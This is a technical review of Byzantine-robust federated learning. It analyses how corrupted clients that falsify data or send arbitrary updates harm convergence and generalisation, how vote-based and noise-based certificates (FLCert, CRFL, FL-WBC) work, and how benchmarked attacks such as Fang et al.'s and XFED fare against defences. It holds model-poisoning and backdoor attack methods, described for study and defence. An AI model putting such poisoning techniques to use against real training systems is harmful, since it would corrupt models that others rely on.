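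The lower bound for arbitrary updates comes from an attack in which the attackers change what they send when a single training example changes. Suppose the loss on an example *z* between −1 and 1 is *z*θ, so that each client's gradient is the average of its examples. Of the ten honest clients, five hold only 1s and five hold only −1s. The five attackers all send 2. SMEA averages the tightest group of ten, which consists of the attackers and the clients at 1. That average is 1.5, which is larger than any honest gradient, and the model moves by 1.5γ per round. If one example at one client changes from 1 to 0, that client's gradient drops slightly below 1, and the attackers notice and send an enormous number instead. SMEA then discards them and averages the honest clients, so the model hardly moves.

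Clients that only falsify data cannot do this. Their datasets are fixed before training, so they cannot wait for a signal, and their gradients are never longer than C. They can still make the server's choice of group unstable. Suppose three clients, one of them corrupted, have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. If the client with gradient 0 has ten examples and the gradient of one example changes from 0 to −1, the client's gradient becomes −0.1. The closest pair is now −0.1 and −1, so the model moves in the opposite direction.

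Plain averaging would not switch sides in this way. Boudou and colleagues note that under data poisoning it is as stable as training without attackers, although its training loss may be arbitrarily bad. Like the result on label poisoning, this shows a drawback of robust rules that does not appear in proofs about the error floor. Those proofs use only the size of the error in each round, and falsified data can already make that error as large as is useful to an attacker. Stability compares two whole training runs, so it also depends on how the attackers respond to a small change.

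Stability is only an upper limit on the generalisation gap, so Boudou and colleagues constructed a case in which the two are proportional. Each client has a single example, and only one honest client's example is random. The gap is then exactly ε/(4(*n* − *f*)), or ε/40 with ten honest clients. They simulated this case with 15 clients and a linear loss. Arbitrary updates produced a larger gap than the worst falsified data for every *f* from 1 to 7.

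But when *f* is below *n*/3, they prove only that arbitrary updates do damage at least on the order of *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is within a constant factor of the damage from falsified data. Most practical threats fall in this range, where it is still unknown whether the true difference is larger.

Boudou and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which test accuracy was lower under arbitrary updates than under falsified data. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, models trained with the geometric median kept most of their accuracy when attackers changed labels but lost most of it when attackers shifted updates slightly. Models that inaccurate have probably failed to learn their training data, which is a problem of optimisation rather than generalisation.

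One possible defence is to make clients prove that they computed their updates from a dataset they committed to in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, allow this without revealing the data. An attacker could then no longer send arbitrary updates, but could still poison the data, because the proofs cannot show that the data are accurate.

### What the non-convex appendix proves

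Boudou and colleagues extend their upper bounds to smooth non-convex losses. Each client computes its gradient from one random example per round, the step size in round *t* is at most *c*/(L*t*) for some constant *c*, and the loss never exceeds ℓ_max. In that case, ε is at most

$$2\left(\frac{2C^2}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{c+1}}\left(q+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)^{\frac{1}{c+1}}\left(\frac{\ell_{\max}T}{m}\right)^{\frac{c}{c+1}}$$

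where q is *f*/(*n* − *f*) for falsified data with SMEA, and √κ for arbitrary updates with any robust rule. Their κ uses the variance in the most variable direction instead of the total spread, but it is still at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). With 5 of 15 clients corrupted and *c* = 1, the bound for arbitrary updates is at least 1.4 times the bound for falsified data.

Both are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that arbitrary updates do more harm. The linear loss in the signal attack is smooth, so with a constant step size arbitrary updates can do at least as much damage in the wider class of smooth losses. A proof that falsified data do less damage is missing. The proof for convex losses needs convexity to keep the two training runs from drifting apart, so on a non-convex loss falsified data might eventually separate them as far as arbitrary updates do.

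The bounds also guarantee little over a full training run. If C, L, ℓ_max and *c* are all 1 and 5 of 15 clients are corrupted, the bound for arbitrary updates falls below the largest possible loss only when T is less than *m*/8. In so few rounds, the client with the changed example would probably never draw it. For exact gradients, where every example affects every step, Boudou and colleagues give no non-convex bound, because uniform stability offers no meaningful guarantee there even without attackers.

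## Are there guarantees that do not depend on the shape of the loss?

Yes, but they cover a model's predictions, not whether its training converges. A certificate guarantees that corrupting some of the clients cannot change the label a model gives to a particular input. One type relies only on counting votes, so it holds for any loss. Two other methods with certified guarantees, CRFL and FL-WBC, depend on convexity or on assumptions that are hard to check.

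An experiment shows how a defence performs only against the attacks tested. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who benchmark 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*, note that researchers typically test each defence in isolation against a few attacks. A certificate based on votes covers every attack, including those not yet invented.

### Counting votes

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trains many global models, each on a small group of clients, and classifies an input by the models' majority vote. A corrupted client can influence only the models whose groups include it.

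The argument is simplest when the groups don't overlap, as in *FLCert*, a later version by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Suppose 21 clients form seven groups of three, and each group trains its own digit classifier. Without an attack, six models label an image as 7 and one labels it as 1. Two corrupted clients can change at most two votes, so 7 still wins by four votes to three. Three corrupted clients in different groups could change three votes, and 1 would then win by four to three. The label is therefore certified for two corrupted clients but not for three.

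Each changed vote takes one from the leader and may give one to the runner-up, so it reduces the lead by at most two. Ignoring ties, the label is safe if

$$\text{votes for the leader} - \text{votes for the runner-up} > 2f$$

An attack may already have altered the votes the server receives, but the same argument works in reverse. If the observed lead exceeds 2*f*, undoing the attack would not change the winner.

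In the 2021 version, the server draws each group of *k* clients at random, so groups can overlap. The share of possible groups that contain at least one corrupted client is one minus a ratio of binomial coefficients. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of all possible models that vote for the leader and the runner-up, the condition becomes

$$p_1-p_2 > 2\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

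Neither argument depends on convexity, smoothness or a bound on the step size. Training can be any procedure that produces a model from a group of clients' data, even one that diverges. The only requirement is that a group without corrupted clients produces the same model whether or not other groups are under attack. FLCert ensures this by fixing the random seed for each group. Differences between honest clients' data may shrink the lead, but they do not invalidate the certificate.

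Cao and colleagues also prove that certifying a larger number of corrupted clients requires assumptions about the training method. Their calculation counts any group with a corrupted member as lost, even if the group combines its updates with a trimmed mean that could withstand this attacker.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the vote labels correctly and certifies for a given *f*. The table gives the reported figures and the largest *f* that even a unanimous vote could certify.

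| Test | Groups | Models | Certified accuracy | Largest possible *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 clients | Random, 10 clients each | 500 | 88% at *f* = 20, 0% at *f* = 61 | 60 |
| MNIST, 1,000 clients | Disjoint | 500 | 81% at *f* = 100 | 249 |
| Smartphone activity data, 30 clients | All possible pairs | 435 | 0% at *f* = 9 | 8 |

The limit in the first row is 60 rather than 66 because the server estimates the vote shares from 500 random groups of ten. Computing the exact shares would require training a model for every possible group, and there are too many.

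The first and last rows come from neural networks trained with federated averaging: a convolutional network for the digits and a network with two hidden ReLU layers for the activity data. The certificates therefore cover non-smooth networks, which the smoothness-based theorems do not, although these networks are small and their tasks are easy.

The method tolerates fewer attackers as the groups grow. With disjoint groups of *k* clients, a unanimous vote tolerates just under *n*/(2*k*) corrupted clients, compared with nearly *n*/2 in many convergence theorems. But with small groups, each model learns from little data. Of the 60,000 MNIST training images, each random group of ten clients has about 600, and each of the 500 disjoint groups has 120 on average.

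Cao and colleagues found that a single model trained on all clients was more accurate than the vote when no clients were corrupted. Larger groups narrowed this difference, but certified accuracy then fell faster as *f* grew. Uneven data also reduced certified accuracy. When 90% of the images of each digit went to one tenth of the clients, certified accuracy was 83% with 10 corrupted clients.

The amount of training each client does depends on how much the groups overlap. Each client belongs to five groups on average in the first test and to 29 in the activity test, and it has to take part in one training run per group. With disjoint groups, each client takes part in only one run. In every version, the server has to store hundreds of models and run all of them on each input.

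The certificate also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger, but only if the lead is large enough on the triggered input itself. Rare inputs, such as those used in edge-case backdoors, may split the vote even without an attack. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure how often this happens. An attacker who can register many fake clients is another danger, because each one counts towards *f*.

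### CRFL: clipping and noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single global model, which avoids training hundreds of them. After each round, the server shortens the parameter vector to length ρ if it is longer, then adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions.

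The certificate covers a much narrower attack. All *f* corrupted clients attack in the same single round, training on examples altered by a backdoor pattern δ and multiplying their updates by a factor *s*. They behave honestly in every other round. The certificate gives a size for δ below which the vote on a test input is the same as it would have been without the attack. The proof has four steps:

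1. It bounds how far the attack can move the global model in that round. If all clients have equal weight and take K local steps, and a fraction *r* of each corrupted batch is altered, the distance is at most

$$2\,\frac{f}{n}\,s\,K\gamma\,r\,L_z\,\|\delta\|$$

   where L_z bounds how fast the gradient changes as the data change.

2. The server's noise partly hides this movement. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, is at most the squared distance divided by 2σ².
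3. Each later round multiplies this divergence by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. If at least a share *p*₁ of noisy copies votes for the leading label and at most *p*₂ for any other, the label is safe as long as the divergence is at most

$$-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$$

Only the first step requires the loss to be convex and smooth. It compares local training on clean data with local training on altered data, and convexity keeps an existing difference between the two from growing by itself. The later steps use only the clipping, the noise and the vote.

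Even the first step may not need convexity. On a smooth non-convex loss, each local step can multiply the existing difference by up to 1 + γL. If γ is at most 1/(LK), the total difference after K steps is at most 1.72γK times the difference in gradients, so the published bound of 2γK times the difference in gradients still holds. Applying the bound to a neural network still requires finding L and L_z. Xie and colleagues say that computing L_z efficiently for general networks is an open question, and they tested only multi-class logistic regression, on loan records, handwritten digits and handwritten characters.

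In their MNIST settings, one of 20 clients attacks in round 10 with *s* = 10, K = 30, γ = 0.001 and *r* = 0.05, while ρ is 3 and σ is 0.01. The formula then gives L_z = 4.1. If one digit gets 70% of the votes and no other gets more than 10%, the certificate covers patterns up to a length of about 1.3. A pattern that turns one black pixel white has length 1, and one that turns two white has length 1.4, so the certificate covers one changed pixel but not two.

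Even this is optimistic. The derivation of L_z assumes that each image, treated as a vector, has a length of at most 1, but the scaling the paper describes, which puts each pixel between 0 and 1, doesn't ensure that. MNIST images typically have a length of about 9, for which the same derivation gives an L_z nearly seven times as large and a certified length of about 0.2. The formula also covers only changes to the image, whereas the attackers in the experiments changed the label as well.

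The third step suggests that honest training after the attack should strengthen the certificate without limit as rounds are added. Xie and colleagues found that the largest certified pattern did not grow with more rounds, and they attribute this to numerical problems in computing Φ. But with ρ = 3 and σ = 0.01, the exact factor per round differs from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰⁰, so no realistic number of honest rounds would help, even if the server computed the factor exactly.

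More noise would shrink this factor but harm the model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, a newer backdoor attack. Noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half, compared with plain federated averaging. A more basic objection, from Cao and colleagues in the FLCert paper, is that a corrupted client can change its data arbitrarily, so one client can defeat CRFL with an attack outside the certificate's limits.

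### FL-WBC: removing an attack that got through

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses an attack that has already changed the global model. It defines the attack's effect as the difference between the parameters with and without the attack. Each later honest gradient step multiplies this difference by approximately I − γH, where I is the identity matrix, γ is the step size, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of an honest client's loss. If the difference lies in a direction where H is zero, honest training leaves it unchanged. The attackers who moved the toy network along its valley exploited the same weakness.

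The defence runs on the honest clients. During local training, each client adds random noise to parameters whose gradient has barely changed since the previous step, which suggests low curvature.

The robustness theorem gives a lower bound on how far the attack's effect moves in the rounds after the attack. It doesn't bound the change in any prediction, and it doesn't show that the effect shrinks. An effect of length 1 that grew to length 3 in the same direction would have moved by 2. The theorem also assumes that

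- no further attack takes place;
- the added noise leaves almost no directions with zero curvature;
- the effect keeps at least a certain size in every round;
- the products of H and the effect are independent and average to zero.

The third assumption is strange for a defence meant to remove the effect, because removing it would make the minimum size zero and stop the bound from growing.

A second theorem shows that federated averaging still converges with the added noise. Its assumptions include smooth, strongly convex losses, and its bound has no term for corrupted clients. As with FedRecover, the method would be unnecessary if losses were strongly convex, so the theorem shows only that the noise does limited harm in that case.

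The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Sun and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, five of them corrupted. In about one round in ten, all five took part with five honest clients, so half the participants were corrupted and the median had no guarantee. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify one chosen image. With FL-WBC at a noise level of 0.4, the attack's effect faded within five rounds, whereas the median and trimmed mean failed to remove it within ten. When clients had the same kind of data, FL-WBC could remove the effect in one round with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. When their data differed, removing it within two rounds reduced accuracy by up to 15%.

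### Certificates and convergence theorems

A certificate guarantees that an attack on a limited number of clients does not change the label the method gives an input, but that label can be wrong. If every group trained a classifier that ignores its data and always outputs 7, the vote would be unanimous. With 500 disjoint groups, the result would be certified against 249 corrupted clients, even though training had not converged to a useful model and the accuracy on MNIST was about 10%. A high certified accuracy rules out such a model, but it is measured on a test set, and no theorem guarantees that it will be high.

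A convergence theorem describes the honest loss or its gradient, and individual predictions can change while both stay small. In the earlier linear example with a small penalty, attackers reversed the sign of one prediction even though the loss was strongly convex. If the sign determines the label, this changes the label too.

Convergence of the parameters can sometimes certify that poisoning will not change a prediction. For a linear model with a strongly convex loss, poisoning moves the final parameters by at most Δ/μ, so the output for an input *x* changes by at most ‖x‖Δ/μ. If the clean output is farther from zero than that, its sign cannot change. In the example, Δ/μ is 2 and the clean output is 0.6, so the prediction is not certified. For general non-convex losses, the theorems bound only the gradient at some point in training, not how far the parameters can move, so the same calculation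 cannot certify a neural network's predictions.

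## How do neural networks behave when federated training is attacked in experiments?

When a fifth of the clients are corrupted, some attacks lower a network's accuracy by a few percentage points and others reduce it almost to the level of random guessing, even if the server uses a defence. When one client in a thousand is corrupted, simple defences usually limit the drop in accuracy to about one percentage point. The theorems are compatible with both results, because their error floors are high in the first case and much lower in the second. But the main experiments measured accuracy, which the convergence theorems do not bound.

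### Attacks on rules with proven guarantees

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, by Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), was an early test of aggregation rules that researchers had presented as robust. In its standard setting, attackers controlled 20 of 100 clients, and every client computed one minibatch gradient per round. In the image tasks, about half of each client's examples came from a single class. In every round, the attackers pushed the global model away from the direction it would otherwise have moved.

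The table shows test error in percent, first without an attack and then with attackers who knew every honest update.

| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 → 80 | 12 → 52 | 13 → 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 11 → 77 | 6 → 23 | 6 → 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 16 → 91 | 10 → 28 | 9 → 29 |
| Tissue images, ResNet-20 | 29 → 81 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 63 |
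| Breast cancer records, neural network | 3 → 17 | 2 → 15 | 3 → 18 |

Attackers who knew only the corrupted clients' data usually did less damage, but they still raised the MNIST network's error to 75% with Krum, 14% with the trimmed mean and 28% with the median. The attacks harmed the convex model about as much as the networks, so non-convexity alone cannot explain the damage.

Yin and colleagues' theorems for the median and trimmed mean do not cover the image tests, because the clients held different mixes of data and sent minibatch gradients. The networks also violate the strongest theorem's convexity assumption, and ResNet-20's loss is not smooth because ReLU has a kink at zero. Fang and colleagues point out that these guarantees leave out constants, so a correct bound can still allow a high error rate.

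The guarantee that the squared honest gradient falls to κG² allows for clients with different data, but this bound is too high to be useful here. With 20 of 100 clients corrupted, the trimmed mean's proven κ is 2.7. In an idealised digit task, all images of a digit are identical and different digits share no pixels. Half of each client's images show one digit, and the model is a logistic regression without bias terms whose weights start at zero. At the start, the spread of the clients' gradients is 1.8 times the squared length of their average. The guarantee therefore allows a squared gradient 4.7 times as large as the one at the start, so even an untrained model satisfies it. Real digits overlap and minibatches add noise, both of which increase this ratio.

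So these results do not contradict the theorems. Training even converged in the everyday sense, since Fang and colleagues report that the training error fell until it levelled off. A server checking for a sudden rise would therefore not have detected the attack. Picking the model with the lowest test error from the whole run helped only a little. With Krum and the less informed attackers, it reduced the MNIST network's error from 75% to 69%.

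### When almost every client is honest

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, argues that such experiments assume far too many attackers. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker who corrupted 25% of its clients would control about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to falsify the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or to control the updates of up to 0.01%, which requires breaking into the devices. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

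They trained networks on handwritten characters spread over 34,000 clients, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and on shopping records with 5,000. Clients held different mixes of classes, and the server sampled 25 to 50 of them per round. With plain averaging, they report these accuracies in percent:

| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
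| Characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports losses on the character task of about 5 points for false data and 2 for arbitrary updates, instead of 2 and 10. The last CIFAR-10 figure also cannot describe a fixed set of corrupted clients among the 1,000, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

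A bigger problem with the conclusion that plain averaging "converges with high accuracy" is that it rests on the highest accuracy the model reaches, which may come before an attacker ruins the model. An attacker can do this with one very large update, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that no learning takes place afterward. They attribute the high accuracy to the many rounds in which the server samples no attacker. But if 0.01% of clients are corrupted and the server samples 50 per round, the chance that an attacker takes part at least once in 500 rounds is 92%. With 5,000 clients per round, which they describe as possible in production, an attacker would take part in 39% of rounds. Plain averaging would then need some way to detect the damage and go back to an earlier model.

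The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Clipping long updates, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum) each kept the drop in accuracy to at most about one point at the fractions of malicious clients the paper describes as realistic. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending arbitrary updates, accuracy was unaffected with the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and fell by less than 5 points with clipping.

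This fits the theory for the trimmed mean. If 0.1% of clients are corrupted and the server samples 50 per round, there is about a 99% chance that none of 500 rounds includes more than two attackers. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end has a proven κ of 0.27, a tenth of the κ in Fang and colleagues' setting. Clipping did about as well, although the paper lists no established guarantee for it.

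Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, the trimmed mean matched plain averaging at 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. This agrees with the earlier proofs that Krum can miss the optimum when honest clients' gradients differ.

### Why newer comparisons disagree

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and training setup. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They split the data evenly or unevenly among clients, which took one or several local steps per round.

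In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested an attack in which corrupted clients never communicate with each other. Each one shifts its own update against the honest direction by an amount meant to pass for normal variation. Their main tests ran the attack on six datasets against plain averaging and nine defences, with 20% of clients corrupted.

The table gives MNIST accuracy in percent. The benchmark figures are averages over eight attacks on updates, with one local step per round. In the XFED test, clients had similar data. SignGuard and FLAME group similar updates and discard those outside the group they classify as honest. FLTrust relies on clean data held by the server.

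| Defence | Benchmark, similar data | Benchmark, different data | XFED attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 13.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 79.5 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 82.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 82.1 |
| SignGuard | 72.2 | 54.7 | 14.1 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 14.1 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 88.1 |

Every defence in the benchmark's table did worse when clients held different data. Under attack, the trimmed mean lost 33 points, whereas without an attack the average over all defences fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. The direction of this change is consistent with the theorems, in which the floor rises with G. When clients held different data, plain averaging did better than the trimmed mean, perhaps because averaging dilutes small shifts, as in the experiment by Baruch and colleagues.

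FLAME was among the benchmark's best defences but failed against XFED. The new attack explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies, because Mouri and colleagues also tested three attacks from the benchmark. On MNIST, those three lowered FLAME's accuracy by a total of 60 points. In the benchmark's closest setting, FLAME averaged 94.4% accuracy across eight attacks, so its losses from all eight add up to at most 45 points. The studies used different networks and training settings, and evidently such details can matter as much as the choice of defence.

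Attacks with the same name can also differ. Fang and colleagues drew random updates from a distribution fitted to the honest ones, and this attack had almost no effect on MNIST. The benchmark's random updates were centred on zero, with a variance that the attacker chose. They reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, a larger drop than most of the sophisticated attacks caused.

Taking several local steps per round seemed to improve accuracy under attacks on updates, but the improvement may come from more training rather than better resistance. With the trimmed mean on unevenly split CIFAR-10 data, accuracy under attack rose from 56.1% to 64.3%. Accuracy without an attack, averaged over defences, also rose by 9 or 10 points.

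FLTrust did well in both studies, although its convergence theorem has a condition that no loss function can satisfy. Krum has a valid κ but did poorly in the benchmark. A defence's accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether its proof is sound. On CIFAR-10, the XFED attack lowered accuracy by 9 points with FLTrust, 22 with Multi-Krum, 26 with the median and 51 with the trimmed mean. Of the last three, the trimmed mean has the smallest proven κ at this fraction of attackers, if Krum's κ is used for Multi-Krum. Its larger drop in accuracy does not contradict the proofs, because κ limits only the worst case.

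Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could corrupt many clients without the cost of coordinating them. That answers one objection in *Back to the Drawing Board*, but an attacker would still have to infect 200,000 devices to control 20% of a million. Their results show what such an attacker could do but don't establish how likely such an attacker is.

### What accuracy reveals about a bound

A drop in accuracy does not refute a convergence theorem, because a model can have a small gradient and still classify badly. For example, a network with smooth tanh activations and all parameters set to zero gives every image the same class probabilities. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10%, but its average gradient is exactly zero, so it satisfies any upper bound on the gradient.

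High accuracy does not verify a bound either. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of examples and always scores the predicted class 2 higher than the other. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves every prediction and the accuracy unchanged, but raises the average logistic loss from 0.33 to 2.0. The magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to the multiplier also grows, from 0.04 to 0.2.

High accuracy also doesn't rule out a successful attack. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, a simple backdoor succeeded 74% of the time on average, while accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack.

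Zhang and colleagues report an average over attacks, but the worst result is more useful for comparison with a theorem, because a theorem covers every attack its assumptions allow. A better attack might do even more damage than the worst result shows, as XFED did against FLAME.

None of these four studies reports the honest gradient's length, the heterogeneity constants G and B, or the curvature of an attacked network. *Back to the Drawing Board* comes closest by plotting how far the trimmed mean moves from the average of honest updates as the attackers falsify more data. This distance is the error that κ limits, but its ratio to the spread of the honest updates cannot be calculated because the plot does not give that spread.

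The experiments from earlier sections only partly fill this gap. Khandelwal and colleagues measured curvature without attackers, Peng and colleagues' gradient distances cover only label poisoning, and the tests of Byz-NSGDM and Muon did not measure the constants in the theorems for those methods.

Much of this would be easy to measure in a simulation, where the researcher knows which clients are honest. The server already holds all the updates needed to calculate both the rule's error and the honest spread, about 4.4 gigabytes for ResNet-18 and 100 clients. The squared error divided by the spread cannot exceed the rule's true κ, whatever the network, so the result would show what fraction of the theoretical floor an attack reaches. Calculating the honest gradient takes one more pass over the honest clients' data. The smoothness constant L is harder to estimate, because curvature measured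 along one training run gives only a lower bound on it.
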